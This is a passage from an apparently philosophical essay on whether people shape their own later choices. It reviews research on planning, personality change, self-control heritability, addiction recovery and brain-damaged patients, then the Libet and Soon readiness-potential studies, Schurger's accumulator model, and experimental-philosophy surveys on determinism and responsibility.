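These experiments can show that a plan is a mediating cause, with its own effects on what the person later does. They do not make participants the ultimate source of their plans. A woman who writes down when she will ring the clinic does so because someone asked her to, and because she is cooperative and wants to avoid cancer. She didn't create her cooperativeness or that desire from nothing. Since the experiments work by causing plans, they couldn't discover an uncaused plan even if one existed.

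### What conscious thought contributes

Making a plan normally involves conscious thought. In 2011 Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs reviewed experiments to see whether conscious thoughts cause behaviour. They included only studies that randomly assigned people to think in a certain way and then measured what they did. These covered planning, mental practice, imagining future events and taking another person's perspective, among other things. In one of the best-known, by Lien Pham and Shelley Taylor, students who spent a few minutes a day picturing themselves studying for an exam did better on it than students who pictured themselves getting a high mark.

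Baumeister and his colleagues concluded that the evidence for conscious causation is extensive and strong, though its influence is often indirect and delayed, and always depends on unconscious processes too. They think consciousness is especially useful for letting things that aren't present influence behaviour, which is what Mara needs when she sits at home on Sunday thinking about Friday.

Pham and Taylor's students were all awake and thinking about the exam, but what they thought about it still made a difference. It is harder to show that the thoughts had to be *conscious* to have this effect. When a researcher gets someone to picture an evening of study, this changes both the person's conscious experience and a great deal of brain activity that the person isn't aware of. To separate the two, the researcher would have to produce the same plan in someone who was unaware of it and see whether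 it worked as well, and nobody has a reliable way of doing that.

Priming experiments offer a partial comparison. People come across a word or picture incidentally, and researchers measure whether it affects what they do next. A participant might see the word "go" during an unrelated task and then act more quickly. *Priming Behavior* (Dai et al., 2023) combined 351 such studies and found an average effect of 0.37, almost the same as the uncorrected average for if-then plans. So a change in behaviour after an experiment doesn't by itself show that deliberation caused it.

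Priming studies don't show that deliberation has no effect. People in them usually see the word but don't know that it is meant to affect them. Other laboratories have also failed to replicate several famous priming results. A prime typically affects what someone does a few minutes later in the same room, whereas the women at the English medical practice had to remember to ring about an appointment some time after filling in a questionnaire. Nobody has shown that a prime can get people to do that.

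In experiments by Bayer and colleagues in 2009, participants formed an if-then plan, and the researchers then flashed the cue too briefly for anyone to see it consciously. The planned response still came more quickly. In other experiments, the plans worked even when people had to do a demanding second task. Conscious attention at the moment of acting therefore seems less important than people would expect. But these participants had formed their plans consciously, and without the plans the flashes would have had no such effect. Mara might likewise say no to Dev on Friday without stopping to think, because she thought about it on Sunday.

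## Long-term studies and patients: how far people change their own conduct

The plans in those experiments mostly concerned a single act, such as a vaccination or a vote, whereas Stilpo's friends credited him with a change in what he was generally like, which would affect many later decisions. The experiments also report averages, and a small average effect could mean that planning helps everybody a little or a few people a lot. We can learn more about who can change, and how far, from studies that follow people for months or decades and from patients who have lost part of the ability.

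### Trying to become a different sort of person

Psychologists usually describe personality with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness to experience. In *You Have to Follow Through*, Hudson, Briley and colleagues (2018) report that between 85% and 95% of people say on questionnaires that they want more of each trait. When researchers instead ask people whether they would like to change anything, about two thirds name something.

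Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, ran two experiments that each followed students for 16 weeks. Students who wanted at the start to increase on a trait tended to rate themselves higher on it as the weeks went by. Something else could have caused both the wish and the change. The British Psychological Society, reporting on the work, suggested peer pressure.

The randomised part of the experiments is therefore more informative. Hudson and Fraley had a randomly chosen group write three goals a week that would bring their behaviour closer to the trait they wanted. One version didn't work. The other trained students to form implementation intentions, and they gained more in extraversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability than the control group. One success in two attempts is encouraging but not strong evidence, and only the students themselves rated their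 progress.

In the 2018 research, Hudson and colleagues studied what people have to do to change. They gave 377 students a weekly list of challenges for the traits they had chosen to work on, such as introducing themselves to someone new. Students completed the most challenges for emotional stability and the fewest for agreeableness. Those who completed two extraversion challenges a week could expect to gain nearly a fifth of a standard deviation in extraversion over the 15-week term, while those who completed none became slightly less extraverted. Hard challenges didn't generally help more than easy ones. Accepting challenges without completing them made no difference on average, and among students who completed the same number, those who had accepted more tended to decline in the trait they were working on.

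Accepting a challenge is like Mara's resolution on Sunday, and completing it is like her refusal on Friday. The result suggests that a resolution changes character only through the acts it leads to. Resolutions still matter, since few people would complete a challenge they had never accepted. But the study had no control group, and students who were already becoming more outgoing may have found it easier to talk to strangers.

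### Who noticed, and how long it lasted

Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues ran a much larger randomised trial, reported in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (2021), which enrolled 1,523 people in a three-month coaching programme on a smartphone app. Participants who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it, and those who wanted less rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners also noticed the increases (0.35) but didn't reliably notice the decreases (0.22). People who want less of a trait often want to worry less, and Hudson and colleagues point out that emotional stability is hard to see from outside.

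The control group waited only a month before getting the app, so the randomized comparison covers only the first month of the programme. The changes were still there three months after the programme ended. At a one-year follow-up they had lasted or grown, but only 157 of the original 1,523 people responded, and those 157 had been more conscientious and less anxious than the people who dropped out.

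Küchler, Borgdorf and colleagues (2025), in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, studied an eight-week course taught in person to 165 people aged 19 to 78. Because people who want to change may flatter themselves on questionnaires, the study also used a reaction-time test of how readily participants associated words like "calm" or "talkative" with themselves. Participants became more extraverted on both measures, but more emotionally stable only on the questionnaires. A year later, the questionnaire gain in emotional stability had lasted, and the gain in extraversion had shrunk a little.

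Older participants changed as much as younger ones, though they also did more of the exercises. Küchler and colleagues suggest that older people's personalities usually change less because they have less desire to change and fewer events prompt it, not because they can no longer change. Their trial randomly assigned some people to a waiting list, but this analysis left that group out, so the figures are only before-and-after changes.

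Haehner, Wright and Bleidorn (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Volitional Personality Change Research*, put such results on a common scale. Over three months, a young adult's traits normally change by about 0.04 standard deviations. Someone with an unusually strong wish to change, but no programme, changes by about 0.14. In seven studies of programmes, the average change was 0.22, but the data were compatible with anything from almost zero to 0.43. These figures come from different groups of people, so the gap between 0.14 and 0.22 shows only roughly how much a programme adds.

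Part of a successful programme's effect may come from the attention participants get and their expectation that they will change, both of which people on a waiting list lack. *Volitional Personality Development* (Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists trials with an active control group among the field's priorities.

### Self-control from childhood onwards

Keeping up a programme takes some self-control to begin with, and people differ in this from an early age. Researchers in Dunedin, New Zealand, have followed about a thousand people born there in the early 1970s. In *The Dunedin Multidisciplinary Health and Development Study*, the team ranks childhood self-control above IQ and family status as a predictor of adult health, wealth, life satisfaction, addiction, crime and parenting. According to the summary in *Adolescent Self-Organization Predicts Midlife Memory in a Prospective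 Birth Cohort Study*, children with less self-control grew up to have lower incomes, more money troubles, worse health and more criminal convictions. *Childhood Self-Control Predicts Smoking Throughout Life* (Daly, Egan and colleagues, 2016) found a similar link with smoking among 21,132 people in Britain, using teachers' ratings from decades earlier.

These findings are not direct evidence that people can influence their own conduct, because a seven-year-old who can wait her turn probably didn't train herself to do it. Whatever gave her self-control may also have made her healthier in some other way. The findings do suggest that people start with very different amounts of self-control, which they will need if they later want to change.

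Twin studies estimate where differences in self-control come from. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds usually grow up in the same home. Suppose, for illustration, that self-control scores correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.3 between fraternal twins. Doubling the gap gives a heritability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of the variation in scores is associated with genetic differences. Because this equals the correlation between identical twins, the estimated contribution of the shared home is zero. The remaining 0.4 covers whatever makes identical twins differ, including measurement error.

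The real estimates are very close to this. *Self‐control and grit are associated with school performance* cites a meta-analysis that put the heritability of self-control at 60% and found that twins did not share the environmental influences behind the other 40%. These might include illness, different friends and chance. Heritability stays about the same through childhood and adolescence, according to *Investigating the association between family connectedness and self-control in adolescence*. That paper also gives a heritability of 51% for delay discounting, the impatience that Ainslie's *k* measures.

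A heritability of 60% means that genetic differences account for 60% of the variation in self-control within a population under current conditions. It doesn't mean that 60% of Mara's self-control came from her genes, or that she can't increase it. If everybody took an effective course, everybody could improve while heritability stayed the same.

*Disentangling the Influence of Socioeconomic Risks on Children's Early Self‐Control* (Ng‐Knight and Schoon, 2016) found that in a cohort of 18,552 British children, several kinds of disadvantage, including parents' low education, were each associated with lower self-control. This is a little hard to reconcile with the twin result. Twins have the same parents, so if parents' education had a large effect, twin studies should have found an effect of the shared home. Perhaps some parents pass on genes that affected their own schooling and also affect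 their children's self-control, or perhaps twin studies underestimate the effect of the home, but children choose neither their genes nor the home they grow up in.

### What recovery from addiction shows

Addiction may seem the clearest case of a person losing all power over later decisions. *Alternative Models of Addiction* (Pickard, Ahmed and Foddy, 2015) describes a long dispute between people who saw addiction as a moral failure and people who saw it as a brain disease that leaves no choice.

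Heyman (2013), in *Addiction and Choice*, uses a survey of more than 42,000 Americans to argue against the disease view of addiction. Interviewers identified those who had ever been dependent on a drug and asked how long the dependence had lasted. The chance of stopping in any given year was roughly the same however long someone had been dependent. The third column of the table gives this yearly chance, calculated as 1 − 0.5^(1/T), where T is the number of years after which half have stopped.

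| Drug | Years until half had stopped | Chance of stopping each year | Long-term remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine | 4 | 16% | about 5%, well into their 40s |
| Cannabis | 6 | 11% | about 8%, well into their 50s |
| Alcohol | 16 | 4% | over 15%, well into their 60s |

"Stopped" here means no longer using the drug at a clinically significant level. People who become dependent on an illegal drug typically do so at about 20, so most have stopped by 30. Only 16% of those currently dependent were in treatment, and Heyman infers that most people who stop do it without professional help. Surveys miss people who have died or whom interviewers can't find, but he thinks there are too few of them to change the overall results.

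Recovery alone doesn't show that people chose to recover, since people also recover from colds. Random outside events that made people stop would also produce a constant yearly chance of stopping. The reasons people give for stopping are better evidence. They include money, fear of prosecution and a wish for their children's respect, and nobody recovers from Alzheimer's disease for reasons like these. *Bridging the Gap between Philosophers of Mind and Brain Researchers* adds that cocaine users abstained for longer in a programme that combined cash rewards with education than in a 12-step programme. It also cites Lee Robins's finding that only 5% of American soldiers who had become addicted to heroin in Vietnam were still addicted in their first year at home. Leibniz would have expected the voyage home to help, but the army arranged it, not the soldiers themselves.

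Someone can respond to rewards and still find it extremely hard to stop. A defender of the disease view can also argue that the people in the last column of the table may differ from the rest. Heyman replies that much of the older research studied only people like these, because it recruited addicts from prisons and hospitals. He explains persistence with the kind of discounting that Ainslie described.

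Heyman's case against compulsion is fairly strong for most of the people in these surveys. But he also reports that people tend to stop sooner if they are married, have more schooling and money, and have no other psychiatric illness. Most addicts seem to keep some power to stop, but how much depends heavily on their circumstances and probably on their genes. Heyman observes that religious and political beliefs are also heritable, and that nobody thinks this makes them compulsive.

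### Patients who can plan but not follow, or value but not imagine

Some patients have lost much more specific abilities. *Disorganized behavior on Link's cube test* explains the Soviet neuropsychologist Alexander Luria's view that after frontal lobe damage, a plan may survive but stop regulating behaviour. Researchers can look for this with the Six Elements Test, in which people divide a short period between six simple tasks while following a rule about the order. An abstract in *First Brazilian Symposium of Frontotemporal Lobar Degeneration* reports that patients with left frontal damage did badly on an adapted version. They could work out a strategy but were more likely to break the rules while carrying it out.

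If Mara had damage like this, she might resolve on Sunday to refuse the game, remember it perfectly on Friday, and play anyway. Sartre's gambler does the same, but he has a healthy brain and has reconsidered his decision. Other frontal patients have trouble at an earlier stage. *Complex functions of human lateral frontopolar cortex* describes an architect who scored average or better on a wide range of tests after his injury but could no longer produce designs and had to retire.

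The amnesic patient K.C. had almost the reverse problem. After a motorcycle accident, he could not remember any event from his life or imagine one in his future. Donna Kwan and colleagues offered him choices between smaller sums now and larger sums later, and found in 2012 that he discounted the later sums about as steeply and consistently as healthy people do, even though he couldn't say what he would do with the money. *Gender-Specific Differences in the Relationship between Autobiographical Memory and Intertemporal Choice* cites similar results for other people with amnesia from damage to the hippocampus, a part of the brain important for memory. When researchers prompted people to imagine spending a future reward, healthy people became more willing to wait for it, but these patients didn't.

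So picturing the future can make people more patient, but they don't need to picture it to value it. K.C. apparently valued it through what Leibniz called blind thoughts. Some evidence points the other way. *Subjective Time in Dementia* reports that patients with early dementia discount the future more steeply the worse their memory and imagination become. Dementia damages many abilities at once, though, so loss of imagination may not be what makes them impatient.

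K.C. also made his choices in a moment, and he wasn't sitting at a card table. If he had resolved on Sunday to refuse a game, he would have forgotten by Friday. He could still have left his money with someone, because that precommitment doesn't depend on memory, but he might not have known he needed to. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* discusses a laboratory gambling game in which some decks of cards lose money in the long run. Patients with hippocampal damage never learned to prefer the good decks. Patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes didn't either, and tended to prefer the decks with high gains and high risks. Mara made her resolution because of last month's loss, and neither group seems able to learn from losses as she did.

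People with a damaged nervous system can sometimes still change themselves deliberately. In *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention*, a randomised trial from 2025, an app with coaching increased conscientiousness in people with multiple sclerosis about as much as in healthy older adults. Only 44 people finished the trial, and the control group was again made up of people on a waiting list.

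### Sapolsky and the luck of having self-control

These differences between people are evidence that having causes does not stop a person's plans from influencing their conduct. Both the frontal patient's failure to follow his plan and Mara's success in following hers have causes. If having causes were enough to make a plan ineffective, Mara's plan would be as ineffective as his, and the injury would have made no difference. In the causal graph, the injury weakens the arrow from the resolution to the refusal, while Mara's upbringing causes her resolution without weakening that arrow.

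The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky draws a different conclusion in *Determined* (2023). He argues that effort and willpower are a matter of luck, as talent is, although many people think of them as a person's own. Willpower depends on the frontal cortex, he says, and genes, conditions in the womb, childhood hardship and recent stress shape the frontal cortex as they shape everything else. He pictures a student at a graduation ceremony and a man collecting the rubbish there, and argues that they would have exchanged places if they had exchanged genes, families and all that ever happened to them. He concludes that nobody deserves to be treated better or worse than anyone else.

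The Dunedin and twin findings fit this well, as do some details of the personality studies. Students who began more conscientious took part in more weeks of Hudson and colleagues' research, so the people who most need more self-control may be the least able to stick with a programme that provides it.

Sapolsky's conclusion is consistent with the argument from the frontal patient, because his conclusion is about the source claim and that argument is about the causal claim. He accepts that people change, but says that circumstances change them.

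The argument from the frontal patient explains why Mara's resolution affects what she does, but it gives no reason to think that she deserves praise for it, or that her brother deserves blame if he has less self-control and keeps playing.

Sapolsky's argument has a gap elsewhere. Biology can show that nobody chose their capacity for self-control, but it can't show that people must have chosen it to deserve anything. This second claim is a philosophical premise, much like the one behind Strawson's regress, and Hartman rejects it. A compatibilist can accept all of Sapolsky's facts and use them to excuse the frontal patient more than Mara. Sapolsky has to say that neither deserves blame, so for him the difference between them matters only for deciding what would help.

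Bandura's objection to Skinner also applies to the claim that circumstances change people. If Hudson and colleagues are right, the students who became more outgoing did so by introducing themselves to strangers, and an explanation that mentioned only their circumstances would leave that out. Mara's brother may have had more disadvantages than she did, and that is a good reason not to despise him. But he can't conclude from it whether he would keep away from the table if he tried, and people with less education, less money and more troubles than average sometimes stop.

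## Brain recordings made before a decision

Resolutions, programmes and recoveries take days or years, but Mara refuses in a moment, while Dev is on the phone. Some neuroscientists who recorded brain activity just before decisions like hers found activity that began before people were aware of deciding. If that activity had already settled the choice, conscious thought would come too late to affect it. This would be a case of bypassing, and Mara would only be finding out what she had already decided.

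### Libet's clock

The argument began with the readiness potential, a slow build-up of negative voltage that electrodes on the scalp detect before people move voluntarily. Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke discovered it in 1965. It can begin a second or more before the movement. Other electrical activity usually hides it in a single recording, so researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them.

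*Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983) compared the start of this build-up with the moment when people felt the wish to move. Five students watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After the first full turn, they could flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. The researchers encouraged them to "let the urge to act appear on its own". After each movement, the students reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move.

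In sets of 40 movements that the students described as entirely spontaneous, the build-up began on average about 550 milliseconds before the muscle became active. The students placed their wish to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active, roughly 350 milliseconds after the build-up began. In sets where they had planned some of the movements, the build-up began about a second before the muscle became active.

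Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain starts, or at least prepares, a spontaneous act before the person is aware of any intention. They thought a person might still veto the movement in the last 150 to 200 milliseconds before it, and the students in their study reported suppressing some urges. They also said their results left room for conscious control of acts that people deliberate about first, as Mara did before refusing.

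The clock reports are not very exact. When the students timed a faint pulse on the hand, they placed it about 50 milliseconds too early on average. When they timed their own movements, they placed them about 85 milliseconds before the muscle became active. Errors of this size are too small to explain a gap of 350 milliseconds. But nobody can check the reported time of a wish as they can check that of a pulse, so the students could have made larger errors in timing the wish.

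### Left or right, seconds ahead

Libet's build-up came before a single kind of movement, so it couldn't show that the brain had chosen between options. In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues gave participants two options. The participants lay in a brain scanner and watched letters that changed every half second. When they felt the urge, they pressed either a left or a right button, then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided.

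Soon and colleagues trained a computer to tell from local patterns of brain activity which button a person would press. Using activity in a region at the very front of the brain, it predicted the choice better than chance seven seconds before the reported time of the decision. The scanner tracks blood flow, which lags behind neural activity, so they put the true lead at up to ten seconds, which is too long to result from a misread clock.

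The accuracy is much less striking than the lead. In the regions that gave the early predictions, it stayed below about 60%, and guessing would give 50%. Information theory offers a way to put this in proportion. Settling a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit of information, and a prediction that is right 60% of the time supplies

1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 ≈ 0.03 bits,

or about 3% of what is needed.

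The accuracy figure alone doesn't show whether participants were leaning very slightly one way and had not yet decided, or whether their brains had decided and the scanner was too imprecise to read the result well. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the experiment with a more powerful scanner, but a better view of the early activity still doesn't show whether it commits the person to a choice. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on both studies, said in a 2008 press release on the science news service idw that the team did not know where the brain makes the final decision, or whether a person could still reverse a decision prepared in this way.

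Soon and colleagues also ran a control task, in which participants consciously chose left or right at a moment the experimenters set. The same region at the front of the brain carried information about the choice while they were making it, so activity there isn't a sign that a choice is unconscious.

### A wandering signal and a threshold

Libet's argument assumes that something begins when the build-up begins. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, explain the build-up without this assumption. They model the activity that leads to movement as a single quantity, *x*, which changes like this:

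dx = (I − kx) dt + noise

*I* is a constant push towards moving. The term *kx* is a leak, which drains activity faster the more of it there is. The noise is a stream of small random kicks. The person moves when *x* reaches a threshold. Schurger and colleagues set *I* at 0.11, *k* at 0.5, the noise scale at 0.1 and the threshold at 0.298, with time in seconds. The model then works as follows:

1. The push raises the activity until the leak cancels it, which happens at I/k = 0.22. This is about three quarters of the way to the threshold, so the push alone never produces a movement.
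2. The noise makes the activity wander around 0.22, with a standard deviation of 0.1/√(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above the average, so sooner or later an ordinary upward drift crosses it.
3. The activity can't jump. A high value usually follows a fairly high value, and a drift takes a couple of seconds to fade.
4. The researcher keeps only the stretches that end in a crossing, lines them up at that point and averages backwards. Early in these stretches the random ups and downs cancel out, but at the end the activity is nearly always climbing. The average therefore shows a smooth rise over the last second or two.

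The same thing happens with the weather. Suppose you pick out every July day when the temperature in a town first passes 30°C and average the temperatures of the days before. The average will climb towards 30°C, because hot days tend to follow warm ones. But nothing at the start of the climb made a hot day inevitable, and many similar warm spells ended without reaching 30°C.

If the readiness potential arises in this way, its beginning doesn't mark a decision. Schurger and colleagues use "decision" only for the crossing of the threshold, which they place about 150 milliseconds before the movement. Their participants reported feeling the urge to move at about the same time, so the gap between the decision and awareness of it mostly disappears.

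Libet and colleagues considered an explanation of this sort in 1983, but objected that some consistent change would still have to start at the beginning of the averaged build-up. In the model, no such change is needed, because the push is present throughout and the average rises only because the selected stretches are those that happened to end in a crossing. This answers the objection in principle, though it doesn't establish that brains work this way.

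Two results in the same paper support the model. Schurger and colleagues chose their values to match how long people waited before moving, and the same values then reproduced the shape of the build-up very closely. They also tested a new prediction that, if activity constantly fluctuates, people should react faster to a surprise signal when their activity happens to be high. Participants did Libet's task, but on some trials they had to press at once when they heard a click. In the second before the click, the voltage was already more negative on the trials with the fastest reactions than on those with the slowest, although nobody knew that a click was coming. Schurger and colleagues said that their study showed only that the build-up could be spontaneous fluctuation.

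### How the model has fared since

Later results are mixed. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action* (2018), Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues had people wait for something to appear on a screen. People could skip ahead whenever they liked, and the researchers compared these skips with ones made on instruction. Brain activity became more alike across trials before a freely chosen skip, which suggests some consistent preparation and not only drift. In *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (2022), researchers predicted mice's lever pulls three to five seconds in advance and found structure in the earlier activity that randomness alone would not produce.

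Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, changed the model by replacing its patternless noise with noise that is correlated over time, as real brain activity is. Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023), in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements*, point out that the constant push is a larger input than the noise. With the model's original values, the push supplies 0.22 of the 0.298 needed.

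In one alternative to the accumulator model, activity climbs in a straight line at a speed that varies randomly from trial to trial. In another, which *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* discusses alongside the accumulator, people sample slow waves that are always present in the brain and tend to move at a favourable point in the wave.

Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, tested whether the early build-up is related to a conscious intention. Participants pressed a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. On roughly half the trials a tone sounded first, and they had to hold still and say whether they had already been preparing to press. In similar earlier experiments, researchers had found a build-up before the tone when people said yes, which suggested that it reflected a conscious intention. Gavenas and colleagues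 suspected that those experiments had included trials on which people were about to move and couldn't stop. When they excluded trials on which people pressed within 200 milliseconds of the tone, the activity before the tone was unrelated to the answers. When they put those trials back in, the apparent link returned.

So the early build-up probably isn't the start of a conscious intention, but that doesn't make it the start of an unconscious one. In the accumulator, straight-line climb and slow-wave accounts, the beginning of the build-up is not a decision of any kind, so Libet's argument faces a serious problem even if Schurger's equation turns out to be wrong. The mouse experiment and the skipping experiment are reasons to keep looking for an early process that has more influence on the choice.

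### When the choice matters

Libet's students had no reason to move at one moment rather than another. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared such arbitrary choices with choices that had consequences. Eighteen people rated a number of charities, then saw the names of two at a time and pressed a key for one of them. In some blocks, they chose which charity should get a $1,000 donation. In others, each would get $500 whichever key they pressed.

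| | Same money either way | $1,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to choose | 1.0 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| Choices that matched earlier ratings | 52% | 91% |
| People with a clear build-up in the last second | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before the meaningful ones. Meaningful choices took longer, but Maoz and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the faster meaningful choices with the slower arbitrary ones. A later signal from the motor cortex, which reflects preparation of a particular hand, was the same for both, so the difference wasn't in how people made the press. Maoz and colleagues suggest that random fluctuations settle arbitrary choices, while the value people place on the options settles meaningful ones.

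The evidence that the build-up was entirely absent is only moderate. In the most direct test, the data were about three times as likely if it was absent as if it was present. The experiment also had no clock, so it doesn't show when people became aware of their choices. A decision about $1,000 might begin unconsciously in some other part of the brain, but showing this would require evidence other than the readiness potential.

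People's ratings of the charities before the main session predicted 91% of their meaningful choices, and 99% when they clearly preferred one charity. Brain scans taken a few seconds before a choice predicted less than 60%. The comparison is a little unfair, because the scanned choices were between left and right buttons, about which people have no considered opinion. The ratings also needn't have caused the choices, since both may have come from preferences people already had. Still, asking a person about an important decision beforehand would predict it better than scanning their brain.

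### Stopping after the build-up has begun

If the readiness potential were the start of an irreversible process, people couldn't cancel a movement once the potential had begun. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* describes an experiment in which Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested this in 2016. Ten people played a game against a computer. They won a point if they pressed a floor button while a light was green and lost one if they pressed it after the light turned red. The computer had learned from earlier recordings to recognise the brain activity that preceded a press, and it tried to turn the light red before they pressed.

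When the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the leg muscle would have become active, people hardly ever moved, although the build-up had started more than a second before. When it turned red later, they could not help starting to move, though some stopped before they reached the button.

When the light turned red and the person didn't move, it might have been a false alarm, with no movement to cancel. To check, the researchers left the light green on 40% of trials and recorded when the computer would have turned it red. Many of these predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before an actual movement. The computer could therefore detect preparation that early, so when no movement followed a red light, the person had presumably cancelled one. A drop in certain brain rhythms, another sign of preparation, also appeared on some of the trials without a movement.

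This doesn't show that Libet's veto is free of prior causes. *There Is No Free Won't* (Filevich, Kühn and Haggard, 2013) reports an experiment in which people chose between responding quickly and holding back for a moment, and earlier brain activity predicted the choice to hold back too. That finding counts against the idea that the veto makes people the ultimate source of their restraint. But the claim that people can influence their own future decisions never required an uncaused veto. In the Berlin game, people stopped because the light turned red and because they had understood beforehand that they should stop if it did. That understanding was effectively an implementation intention, and it controlled what they did in the last fraction of a second.

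### What the participants had already decided

Libet's students had also agreed, before the recordings began, to flex a wrist at some point in the next few seconds. *The performance of mind* (2026) argues, against the usual reading of the experiment, that the students consciously decided to move before any build-up of brain activity, and that only their awareness of the exact timing came late. *Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* (2025) likewise answers Libet by treating freedom as a process that extends over time, so that a person's control needn't all occur in the moment before a movement.

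The accumulator model can include this earlier decision. Schurger and colleagues interpret the constant push, *I*, as the demand to produce a movement fairly soon, which participants take on when they accept the task. With their values, the equation gives an average wait of about six seconds, which rises to nearly three minutes if *I* is zero and everything else stays the same. The noise largely determines when a person moves, but the push is the reason they move within seconds rather than minutes. The model doesn't prove that a conscious agreement sets the push, but the students presumably wouldn't have kept flexing their wrists if nobody had asked them to.

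Agreeing to the task doesn't explain why someone moved after eight seconds rather than nine, or pressed left rather than right. Conscious thought may have contributed nothing to those details. But the instructions had asked people not to plan them, so they were leaving the details to chance, like someone who agrees to toss a coin. Mara may be unable to say why she took the left-hand mug from the shelf, but that is no reason to doubt that she refused the game because of her resolution.

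Everyone in this debate accepts that earlier brain states cause people's decisions. The claim that earlier thoughts don't cause them is different and much stronger. Thinking involves brain activity, so activity before a decision may well be part of how an earlier thought has its effect. (Kim's exclusion argument is about whether the thought does anything beyond the activity that makes it up, and timing can't settle that.) To test the stronger claim, researchers would have to change what people think beforehand and see whether their later choices stay the same. The experiments on plans did this, and the choices changed. Libet and Soon and their colleagues didn't try it. Maoz and colleagues came close, because they varied what people believed a key press would do. People chose in line with their values when they believed that money depended on the key press, and almost at random when they believed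 that nothing did.

Suppose a scanner had picked up activity in Mara's brain ten seconds before she made her resolution on Sunday, and this activity predicted the resolution perfectly. The activity would be one more cause of the resolution, like her upbringing. To find out whether the resolution made a difference to what she said to Dev, somebody would still have to stop it from forming, and a better scanner couldn't do that.

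## What people believe about caused choices, and what the belief does

Suppose Mara reads about these brain recordings on Thursday evening. She may rightly conclude that her resolution has causes, then infer that it will make no difference on Friday. That inference is invalid, but believing its conclusion would leave her little reason to keep the resolution. Researchers have studied how often people make this inference and whether people behave differently after reading that free will is an illusion.

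### French fries in Universe A

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) asked students at the University of Utah to imagine two universes. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including John's decision to have French fries at lunch. In Universe B, earlier events completely cause everything except human decisions. Mary also decides to have French fries, but she could have chosen something else even if everything before her decision had been the same. Over 90% of the students thought our universe was more like B.

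Some students then answered the abstract question of whether a person in Universe A can be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86% said no. Others read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these students, 72% said Bill was fully responsible. The two majorities can't both be right, because if nobody in Universe A can be fully responsible, Bill can't be.

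Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger at Bill was interfering with a theory that people otherwise hold. To check, they compared two crimes by particular people, one much more upsetting than the other. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024), in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, give the percentages of students who held each man responsible:

| Crime | Universe A | Universe B |
|---|---|---|
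| Mark cheats on his taxes | 23% | 89% |
| Bill sexually assaults a stranger | 64% | 95% |

Anger seems to be only part of the explanation. Florian Cova and colleagues asked similar questions of patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotion, and the patients still held people in concrete stories responsible. A later meta-analysis of 30 studies also found that emotion had a fairly small effect.

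Participants gave compatibilist answers about milder conduct in an earlier story by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues, in which genes and upbringing completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The identical twins Fred and Barney grow up with different adoptive families, the selfish Jerksons and the kindly Kindersons, and each turns out like his family. Of the participants, 60% thought Fred deserved blame for doing something wrong, and 64% thought Barney deserved praise for doing something right. Reading that both twins can still deliberate about what they do may have affected these answers.

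### Do caused thoughts do anything?

Nahmias and Dylan Murray proposed that many people who deny responsibility in Universe A have misread the story. They take it to mean that beliefs, wants and decisions have no effect on action, which is called bypassing. A compatibilist would also deny responsibility in a world where that was true.

In a 2011 study, Nahmias and Murray gave each of about 250 people one of four stories about a determined universe, then asked how much they agreed with seven statements. Three were that people in that universe could have free will, be responsible and deserve blame. Three more were that what people decide, want or believe has "no effect on what they end up doing", and the last was that people have no control over what they do. The more strongly participants agreed with these last four, the less freedom and responsibility they attributed to people in the story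 (a correlation of −0.73). Participants also agreed with these four more after abstract stories than after concrete ones.

The statement about control is a poor test of bypassing, because an incompatibilist could accept it without thinking that wants have no effect on what people do. Agreement with the other three statements is harder to explain that way. If John had wanted soup, presumably he would not have ordered French fries, even in Universe A.

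Rose and Nichols, in *The Lesson of Bypassing*, objected that the causation behind the correlation could run the other way. People might first decide that nobody in Universe A has free will, and only then agree that decisions there have no effect. They asked each of 60 people about either Universe A or Universe B. Once they knew how someone had answered about freedom and responsibility, knowing which universe that person had read about didn't help them predict the bypassing answers. We would expect this if the judgment about freedom came first. The opposite order fitted the data badly.

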